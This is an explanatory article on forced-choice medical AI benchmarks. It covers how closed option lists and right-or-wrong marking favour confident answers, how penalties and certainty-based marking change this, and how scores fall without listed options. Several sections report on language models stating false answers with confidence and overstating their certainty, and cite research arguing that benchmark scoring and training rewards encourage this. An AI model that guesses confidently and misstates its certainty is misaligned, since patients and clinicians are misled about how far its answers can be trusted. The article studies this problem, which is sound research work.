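# Forced-choice answer formats in medical AI benchmarks and confident diagnosis under uncertainty

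## What is a forced-choice medical benchmark?

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to compare AI models' performance in medicine. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the best-known benchmarks use a forced-choice format, in which the model must pick one answer from a fixed list and cannot decline, hedge or ask a question. Developers borrowed this format from the written exams that medical students and doctors take.

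Here is an invented item of this kind. It begins, as exam questions often do, with a vignette, a short written patient case.

> A 34-year-old woman has had sharp pain on the right side of her chest for two days. It is worse when she breathes in. She flew home from Australia a week ago and has had a mild cold since. Her temperature is 37.6 °C, her pulse is 96 and her oxygen saturation is 96%. What is the most likely diagnosis?
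>
> A. Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung)
>
> B. Pneumonia
>
> C. Viral pleurisy (an inflamed lining of the lung)
>
> D. Strained chest muscle

Suppose the key is C. A model that replies "C" gets the point, and that is the end of the matter.

A doctor who saw this woman would keep both pleurisy and the clot in mind, because pleurisy may well be the most likely explanation but the clot is the one that could kill her. Before settling on a diagnosis, the doctor might ask about a swollen calf or the contraceptive pill, and order a blood test and a chest X-ray. If everything looked reassuring, the plan might be painkillers and an instruction to come back if the pain got worse. None of these steps is among the answer options, and a model that picked the clot would score zero, the same as a model that picked the strained muscle.

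### Four features of the format

The term "forced choice" covers four properties, and a test can have some of them without the others.

1. Closed list: the model sees the candidate answers, and the right one is normally among them. The others are distractors, answers that are plausible but wrong.
2. Single answer: the model cannot rank the options, or reply that two of them are about equally likely.
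3. No questions: whatever is in the prompt is all the evidence the model will ever get.
4. Right-or-wrong marking: an answer earns full credit or none, however close it came and however sure the model was.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) removed only the closed list of options. Models answered 2,576 exam questions in free text, meaning in their own words with no options shown, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The models still had to settle on an answer, could not ask questions, and were marked simply right or wrong. Exams with "mark every true statement" questions keep the closed list but allow more than one answer. Simulated consultations let a model interview a software patient, but can still end in one diagnosis scored right or wrong.

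When a model commits too readily on a forced-choice test, any of the four could be the cause, and fixing one may not fix the others. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. The chest pain question has no option for this, and adding one would not help much if abstaining still scored zero. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An answer of just "C" states no confidence, so an ordinary accuracy score can't measure calibration.

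### The four main datasets

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most-cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, using real exams and mock tests that were free online. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), including 1,273 in the test set. The questions average more than 100 words. To comply with fair-use law, the team deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four options. Some questions have therefore presumably lost their most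 plausible wrong answer.

MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much bigger, with 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 words, so a typical one tests a single fact and doesn't describe a patient. The answers to the official test set are not public, so researchers tend to report scores on the validation questions.

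*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedBullets to provide newer and harder material. The benchmark contains 308 questions that a study website of the same name posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The questions imitate Steps 2 and 3 of the USMLE, which rely more on clinical reasoning than Step 1 does. Each question has five options, and Chen and colleagues also made a four-option version. Removing one option raised the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 60.7% to 66.2%.

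Unlike the other benchmarks, *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) has questions about research findings rather than patients. They come from papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeats afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 of these questions, 500 of which make up the test set.

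That "maybe" is the only built-in uncertain answer in the four datasets. The PubMedQA team added it to cover uncertain cases, and it is the correct answer to 11% of the labelled questions. It is a verdict on what the study found, not a way to abstain, and it is marked like any other option. A model that answers "maybe" because it cannot tell therefore scores zero whenever the correct answer is yes. A qualified yes is also hard to distinguish from a maybe. For example, one question is whether counting ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone test do. The answer key lists "maybe", but all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered yes.

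Pal and colleagues also dropped questions with no best answer, and the PubMedQA team dropped those on which its two labellers could not agree. Removing ambiguous questions makes sense for a test with one correct answer per question, but it leaves few cases in the data where committing to an answer would be a mistake.

### Why examiners and developers use it

A single-best-answer question, or "one-best-answer" question in NBME (2021), is a multiple-choice question written so that one listed option is better than the rest. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps write the USMLE, used only this kind of question when it published that guide for question writers. The main alternative asks candidates to mark every true statement, but in NBME's experience, few medical statements are wholly true or wholly false. Candidates often have to guess what the writer had in mind, which is not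 a medical skill, to decide whether a statement is true enough to mark.

A single-best-answer question avoids the problem because its distractors don't have to be false. One sample item in the guide describes a 32-year-old man with four days of spreading weakness, ten days after a respiratory infection, with no tendon reflexes and normal sensation. Experts would agree that several of the five listed diagnoses are somewhat likely, and that Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves, is the most likely. The format therefore allows uncertainty about the diagnosis, but not disagreement about which option is most likely. An exam committee would probably return the chest pain question for revision, or add a finding such as a swollen calf to make one diagnosis the most likely.

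Another of the guide's rules relevant to AI testing is that a candidate should usually be able to answer correctly after reading the case with the options covered. When a question meets this standard, the list of options mainly makes marking easier.

Single-best-answer questions also let an exam cover many topics, and NBME says a reproducible score typically requires 100 or more of them. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies US specialists, gives four reasons for using only this format, in guidance on the website of the American College of Veterinary Internal Medicine (ACVIM (2025)). It says such exams are easier to develop, are easier to run and score, give more meaningful results, and can devote a larger share of their questions to synthesis and clinical judgement. The last reason seems to conflict with the common complaint that multiple choice only tests recall.

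Forced-choice questions make AI models easier to grade and compare. Qiao Jin, the first author of PubMedQA, writes on a personal website that a predefined set of answers lets anyone measure accuracy "without requiring clinical experts". Free text is much harder to mark. Doctors are slow and expensive graders, and *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains that software counting shared words fails when two answers mean the same thing in different words. A newer option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's free-text answers, but it can also make mistakes. An answer key requires no such judgement and stays the same over time. The best system in the 2020 MedQA paper got 36.7% on the English questions, and a team running the same test set today can compare its result directly with that score.

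Marking is a little less mechanical in practice than it sounds. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that some models picked the right option but were marked wrong because they did not follow the answer scaffold, the part of the prompt that dictates the form of the answer (such as "choose A, B, C or D"). Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for something short. The team had to write a more forgiving grading program. Still, this problem can be fixed in software, and it is much easier to solve than the problem of grading a page of clinical reasoning.

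Forcing a model to choose is also useful because it at least measures whether the model's first choice is any good. A model that can write freely can list seven diagnoses, one of which will often be right, but someone then has to decide how much credit the list deserves. A doctor can keep several possibilities open for a while, but eventually has to treat the patient for something. The format also works well as a cheap screen. Jin suggests that a model that cannot score more than 60% on MedQA should not go forward to clinical evaluation, much as a student who fails the USMLE does not get to practise.

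### The objection

In February 2025 Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer criticised the use of medical exams as AI benchmarks in "It's time to bench the medical exam benchmark", published in *NEJM AI*. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that exam questions cannot measure clinical ability because real cases are messier and call for more nuanced decisions. The exams also leave out most of what hospitals want these systems to do, such as summarising conversations, and they reflect what doctors know while neglecting nurses and other staff. Raji says exams are popular because they are "just the most available medical tests out there", and worries that optimism that began with exam scores is now leading people to try these systems on real patients.

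Alaa and colleagues question whether medical benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. A licensing exam is a proxy for clinical ability. Examiners refined it over decades by watching how people perform, and a person who passes has other training that the exam doesn't test. Nobody has shown that the proxy works for a language model. Alaa and colleagues propose checking this by matching MedQA vignettes with the records of similar real patients and seeing whether accuracy on the vignettes predicts accuracy on the records.

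García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration scored 94.8%. But how hard a question was for people correlated only loosely with how hard it was for the models (0.40). In their simulation, the expected correlation was about 0.63 if the models were simply stronger candidates of the same kind. The researchers conclude that a model's score is not equivalent to a person's as evidence of human-style competence, and add that their results do not invalidate the exams for people.

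Much of this objection is about exams, and only part of it is about forced choice. A benchmark built from real hospital records could still have a closed list of options, a single correct answer, no chance to ask questions and right-or-wrong marking. It would address some of Raji's complaints but not the problem in the example of the woman with chest pain. Critics and defenders are also closer than the title suggests, and they disagree mostly about what claims a high score justifies. Jin defends multiple choice as a screen but also calls it unrealistic, since real life comes with no list of choices.

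### Scores in 2026

The scores are now very high. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on all four datasets on 23 and 24 September 2026, with these results under ordinary multiple choice:

| Dataset | Questions used | Human "expert" score | GPT-4 (2023) | Best score (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.0% | 86.1% | 94.7% (Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 90.0% | 73.7% | 83.8% (Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) |
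| PubMedQA | 500 | 78.0% | 81.2% | 81.6% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) |
| MedBullets | 303 | none published | not reported | 89.1% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

Every model cleared MedQA's 60% pass mark, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which got 67.5%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal took the human figures from *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024), and these figures are not all the same kind of measure. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average mark of the top scorers, or "merit candidates", in the Indian exams. The 78% for PubMedQA is a single labeller's score. The models are clearly ahead of the human figure only on MedQA. Their lead on PubMedQA is within the margin of error, and they are behind on MedMCQA.

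Models have scored slightly higher on MedQA in other tests. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard with 96.5%, and GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were within 0.2 points of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, two specialised clinical tools. According to System Health, a software company that repeated the exercise with its own product, the model was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the test was a sample of 500 MedQA questions. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, but those models have little room to improve on MedQA.

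Some of the remaining errors may reflect faults in the answer keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison covered twelve of the fourteen models, and all twelve missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. On 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same answer. The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No independent clinician has ruled on them, and models with similar training data can share a mistake. Only 12 of the 107 questions come from MedQA, while 42 come from PubMedQA, or 8.4% of its test set. A recurring problem in PubMedQA was whether a qualified finding should count as "yes" or "maybe".

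## Why does the format favour a confident answer?

The format favours a confident answer in two ways. Limiting answers to a fixed list can raise an option's probability without any new evidence about the patient, and right-or-wrong marking gives any guess a higher expected score than "I don't know". Both effects follow from arithmetic, so they apply even to a perfectly calibrated model. It is much harder to establish whether such tests have also made models overconfident outside the exam.

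### The closed list

Suppose a model reads a vignette and gives a probability of 40% to a disease that isn't among the options. It gives options A to D 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. In free text, its best answer would be the unlisted disease. On the test it has to pick a letter, and the four options have only 60% between them. Dividing each figure by 60% makes them add up to 100% again:

| Diagnosis | Before seeing the list | Restricted to the list |
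|---|---|---|
| Unlisted disease | 40% | – |
| A | 30% | 50% |
| B | 15% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 16.7% |
| D | 5% | 8.3% |

Option A has gone from 30% to 50%, and from second place to first, although the model has learned nothing about the patient.

This reasoning is sound for an exam candidate. Question writers put the best answer on the list, so a disease missing from the list almost certainly isn't the answer they want. But that is evidence about the exam, and a real patient may have a disease that isn't on the list. The 50% is the chance that A matches the key, assuming the list contains the right diagnosis. To get the chance that the patient has disease A, we multiply by the 60% chance that the list contains the right diagnosis, which brings us back to 30%.

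Real models may not rescale their probabilities this neatly. Still, a one-letter reply gives them no way to express the missing 40%.

### The marking

Ordinary marking gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while a blank earns nothing. So answering is better whenever p is above zero, even for option D, where p is 8.3%.

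Examiners can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores zero, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Under a penalty of 3, choosing option A at 50% confidence would lose a point on average, so the model should leave the question blank.

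Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks and a wrong answer earns none, it again makes sense to answer only when confidence is above 75%.

Many exams already penalise wrong answers, but much less heavily. The classic correction for guessing deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with k options. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, so someone who guesses at random gets, on average, one right for every three wrong and scores zero. Putting 1/(k − 1) into the formula for the bar gives just 1/k, or 25% for four options.

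If one of the four options is right, their probabilities add up to 100%, so the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being correct. Under the correction for guessing, a candidate's best guess therefore never scores worse on average than a blank. The correction removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but answering every question still gives the highest expected score.

An example with two models and 100 cases shows how much the penalty matters. On 70 cases, both models answer and are right 95% of the time. On the other 30, one model gives its best guess, which is right 40% of the time, and the other abstains. On average, the model that guesses gets 78.5 cases right and 21.5 wrong, while the one that abstains gets 66.5 right and 3.5 wrong.

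| Penalty for an error | Confidence bar | Guesser's score | Abstainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| 1/3 (correction for guessing, four options) | 25% | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 57 | 63 |
| 3 | 75% | 14 | 56 |

The two models have the same medical knowledge, but plain accuracy puts the guesser 12 points ahead of the abstainer. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the guesser falls 42 points behind. The order flips when the confidence threshold for answering passes 40%, the accuracy of the guesses. A more informative report gives both coverage, the share of cases a model answers, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those cases. The guesser has 100% coverage and 78.5% selective accuracy, while the abstainer has 70% coverage and 95% selective accuracy.

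Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that aren't specifically medical. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. When the prompt stated the marking rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

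The right penalty depends on what happens after the answer, so no formula can set it. A penalty of 3, which means that one error cancels out three right answers, may be too harsh for a tool that suggests ideas to a doctor and far too lenient for one that tells people with chest pain to stay at home. A single penalty also treats all errors alike, whether the model has missed a blood clot or a strained muscle. Abstaining has a practical downside too, since somebody still has to see the other 30 patients.

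### What medical examiners have tried

Medical schools have used penalties and "don't know" options for decades, with mixed results. Dutch schools use a progress test that students in all six years sit four times a year. It covers what a graduate should know, so first-year students can't be expected to answer most of it. According to *The progress test of medicine*, the schools added a question mark option so that these students could admit they didn't know instead of being forced to guess, and because the schools thought it important for students to learn that they cannot know everything. Wrong answers carried the classic correction for guessing, a deduction that *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* gives as 1 point for a question with two options, falling to 0.25 for one with five.

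Under that rule, choosing the question mark never helps a student's score on average, and the student gets no benefit from partial knowledge. When the schools asked students who had chosen it to mark their best guess as well, they found that students got a higher percentage of questions right if they had to answer every one.

*The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) measured the side effects in 337 Dutch radiology residents. Each resident took 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a 1-point penalty for errors, then 100 similar questions with neither. Under that penalty, answering scores at least as well on average as "don't know" when the chosen answer is at least 50% likely to be right, which is always true of the best guess between two options. The residents nevertheless chose "don't know" on more than a quarter of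 the questions.

That caution affected their marks. Use of the "don't know" option explained about 8% of the variation in scores after the researchers allowed for knowledge, training length and gender. Scores were also more reliable with the option than without it, meaning more consistent from question to question (0.74 against 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect). The option therefore reduced the noise from guessing but added a bias against cautious people.

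In 2022 the Dutch schools dropped the question mark option for medical students when they moved to a computer test that adapts its difficulty to each student and requires an answer to every question. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 students who took both versions. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had used the question mark more tended to do better on the new one. The effect was about twice as strong in the first year as in the fifth, and it reversed within some groups of fifth-years, who may have been using the option strategically. The missing question mark may not fully explain these results, since the new test differs in other ways too.

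It is unclear whether penalties for wrong answers put women at a disadvantage. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports one exam in which men and women left different numbers of questions blank under negative marking, and another scoring method narrowed the gap. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no significant difference between men's and women's scores, although it cites older studies that did.

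Certainty-based marking takes a different approach. Students answer every question but also say how sure they are, on a scale from 1 to 3. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, described the scheme in the 1990s, when physiology departments in London were using it for practice questions:

| Stated certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
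|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The last column follows from the marks, since the three levels earn p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6 points on average. Levels 1 and 2 earn the same when p is two-thirds, and levels 2 and 3 when p is 80%. Students therefore lose marks on average if they overstate or understate their certainty. A guess at level 1 still earns something, as under ordinary marking, but the examiner can see that it was a guess.

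Medical students seem to manage this quite well. In Gardner-Medwin's early practice sessions, answers at the three certainty levels were right 56%, 71% and 83% of the time, all within the intended ranges. Gardner-Medwin later analysed 17 real exams at University College London, each with more than 300 students, in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006). Certainty-based marks had a reliability of 92.4%, compared with 88.7% when counting only right answers. The analysis raised the marks of students whose certainty was badly off, by more than 2% on 18% of papers because of underconfidence and on only 3.1% because of overconfidence. These students had practised with the scheme, so people meeting it for the first time might do worse.

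The benefits for learning are less clear. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, found no effect on exam scores, but each of their 389 students had very little exposure to the scheme, using it in only one practice module. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022) surveyed students in *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, and 78% called the scheme fair and 94% useful. Some still worried about stress in graded exams, or thought it would punish people who are too self-critical.

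None of these schemes distinguishes a harmless error from a dangerous one. Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017), in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, suggest doing so by recording both how certain students are and whether they avoid unsafe options.

Caution distorts the score of an exam meant to measure knowledge. The Dutch objection to the question-mark option is weaker for an AI system that will advise patients, because we also want to measure whether it knows when not to answer. But a single penalised score still mixes knowledge with caution, so two models can reach the same score with different amounts of each.

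### From one answer to a trained model

A model that replies "A" when told to choose A, B, C or D has followed an instruction, and may behave differently with a patient who gives no such instruction. The broader claim is that this kind of scoring has made models more likely to answer confidently when uncertain, whatever the format. This can only be true if the scores affect the models. Developers might reward right answers directly during training, or build several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark results.

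*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for the broader claim. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

The paper first traces some confident errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to benchmarks. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as a crude classifier by treating likely statements as true and unlikely ones as false. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong,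 even if the data contain no mistakes.

Later training should teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but right-or-wrong marking discourages this. The paper generalises the expected-score argument above, proving that under such marking abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. The researchers then checked ten popular benchmarks, none of them a dedicated medical test. Nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore tend to score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

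The paper proposes keeping the existing benchmarks and stating the marking rule in the prompt. For example, the prompt might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula makes it 3.) The same model could then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

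In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how marking could influence a developer's choices. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard had the model answer twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the marking rule, the models with the safeguard scored better at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

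The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the prompt had set 75% as the threshold. These were leading models at the time of testing, but they are not the strongest of late 2026.

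I think this shows convincingly that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's overconfidence it has caused. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala describes the original work as "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows that accuracy scores would favour the wrong choice, without showing that any developer made that choice because of them.

Overconfidence may also have other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing, but also blames training on human feedback, which it says rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. That stage relied heavily on human preferences, so the change may reflect human feedback and doesn't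 show that benchmark marking was responsible. If people prefer confident answers, new marking rules for benchmarks will solve only part of the problem.

"I don't know" is also often a poor answer. The woman with chest pain in the earlier example would get little help from a model that simply abstained. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, and that a model can also hedge or ask a question.

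### What training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about training. It measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. An LLM judge classified the replies and was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

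Training a model to reason at length before answering seemed to make it worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, than in the ordinary models they were built from. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. When s1.1 had more room to reason, it became more accurate but no better at abstaining.

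This test does not isolate the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, because the developers of both reasoning models trained them to imitate worked solutions from other models. Tülu 3 allows a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example replies and from comparisons between better and worse replies, but fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesise that such a clear-cut reward teaches models to handle uncertainty badly.

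One of their results doesn't fit that explanation. On questions with missing context, the closest match to an incomplete vignette, Tülu 3's abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, before the model had received any reward for correctness. The researchers think the training examples may have included too few questions of this kind. Failing to abstain on such questions is a serious weakness for medical use. On MediQ, a set of medical questions that often lack key details about the patient, models almost never abstained when they should have.

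To isolate the effect of the format, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same medical cases, one with listed options and one without, then test both on unfamiliar cases where they can abstain. To isolate the effect of scoring, they could give both copies the options and vary only the penalty for errors. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their evidence makes it plausible that scoring affects training, but doesn't show how large the effect is in medicine.

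If right-or-wrong rewards are part of the problem, developers can also reward models for stating their confidence honestly. Suppose a model states its confidence with each answer and scores 1 point if right or 0 if wrong, minus the square of the gap between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. The Brier score, a common way to score stated confidence, is based on the same squared gap. If a guess has a 40% chance of being right, the model averages 0.16 points by stating 40% confidence and −0.2 by claiming to be certain. The model still does best by choosing the most likely answer, but overstating its confidence lowers its average score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, explores this kind of training.

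A reward like this would change how answers are marked, but it would not address the closed list of options. If the right answer is always among the options in training, a model can be perfectly calibrated on those questions when it gives option A a 50% probability. It would still be overconfident about a patient whose disease might not be on the list, for whom the right probability for A is 30%.

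## How much do listed answers raise accuracy scores?

Researchers have tested this by giving the same models the same questions with and without answer options. Options raised large models' scores by an average of about 4 points in one study and 39 in another. Differences in how researchers mark free-text answers probably explain much of that spread. Blind guessing explains only about 6 points of the 31-point gap in the most recent study. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model could produce the answers without options, but comparing multiple-choice scores is a fairly good way to tell which models are better.

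### The same questions without the options

The fall from 82.3% to 50.9% that Nananukul and Kejriwal found in September 2026 is an average over twelve models. Each model answered the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets twice, once with four options and once with none, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the correct option. Every model lost at least 23.9 points. Eight of the twelve are shown here:

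| Model | With options | Without options | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |

The two MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, had the largest falls. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. This is possible, but two models from one family are weak evidence, and on MedBullets, MedGemma 4B's fall was no larger than average.

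Some of the fall in accuracy without options may also come from the models reasoning less. According to the paper's cost records, the models used about a third as many tokens (the word fragments they read and write) per question without options as with them. The two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B used only about a tenth as many, and their accuracy fell the most. Shorter prompts account for some of the difference in tokens, but the models probably also did less step-by-step reasoning. Switching off Qwen 3.5 9B's reasoning mode in the multiple-choice test lowered its score by about 3 points, so less reasoning is unlikely to explain most of its 37-point fall, although reasoning may matter more when there are no options to compare.

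The judge could also have caused part of the fall by rejecting good answers. To check, the researchers had a veterinarian review 50 of its verdicts, half of them rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections, and called the other one borderline. But with only 25 rejections reviewed, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 11%, which would lower the accuracy score by 5 or 6 points.

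*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, March 2025) made a similar comparison using a set of paired questions called FreeMedQA. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, lost an average of 39.4 points when the options were removed, while human test-takers lost 22.3 points. Some drop is therefore normal, since people also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise it, but the models lost 17 points more than the humans.

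### A study that found almost no fall

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, got a very different result. They tested eleven models, the newest from August 2025, on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The five large models scored only 2.5 to 4.8 points lower in free text than in ordinary multiple choice. All six small models scored 5 to 12 points higher in free text.

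The two studies share some models and datasets, so it is possible to compare them directly:

| Model and dataset | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with options | Without | Cocchieri and colleagues: with options | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 90.6% | 68.2% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3% | 62.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8% | 34.5% | 70.8% | 65.2% |
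| MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 85.5% | 43.1% | 65.7% | 73.0% |

For the GPT-OSS models, the multiple-choice scores almost match, while the free-text scores are more than 20 points apart. MedGemma 4B is stranger, because even its multiple-choice scores differ by 20 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed the MedGemma models through a different provider from the other models, which is another reason to be cautious about the claim that medical models depend more on the answer options.

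One difference between the studies is their choice of questions. Some exam questions make no sense without their options. For example, one MedMCQA question asks for the true statement about a type of baby tooth, which could be almost anything. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions, while Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove them and reword the rest. This removed about 28% of MedMCQA's questions. If models scored zero on a similar share of the MedMCQA questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's free-text test, that would account for about 8 of the 31 points. But only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions were removed, far too few to explain the difference on that dataset.

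A difference in marking is a more likely explanation there. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge compared each answer only with the correct one. In ReMedQA, a judge saw all four original options and decided which one the answer matched. If the answer matched none of them, a second judge decided whether it was correct.

In the first section's example of the woman with chest pain, the correct answer in the key is viral pleurisy. If a model writes "inflammation of the lining of the lung", a judge who sees only the key might reject the answer because it doesn't mention a virus, but a judge who sees all four options would match it to C, because the other three are a clot, pneumonia and a strained muscle. The second judge would accept the answer because it is closer to the correct option than to the distractors, even though the model never saw the list.

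Neither method is clearly right. Marking against the key can count a sound answer as wrong because it is less specific than the exam writer's wording or proposes a different but reasonable next step. Matching to the options can give credit to an answer too vague to act on. The studies also used different prompts and reasoning settings, so marking may not explain the whole difference. A free-text score is hard to interpret without knowing how answers were marked, and the 31-point fall is not a direct measure of missing medical knowledge.

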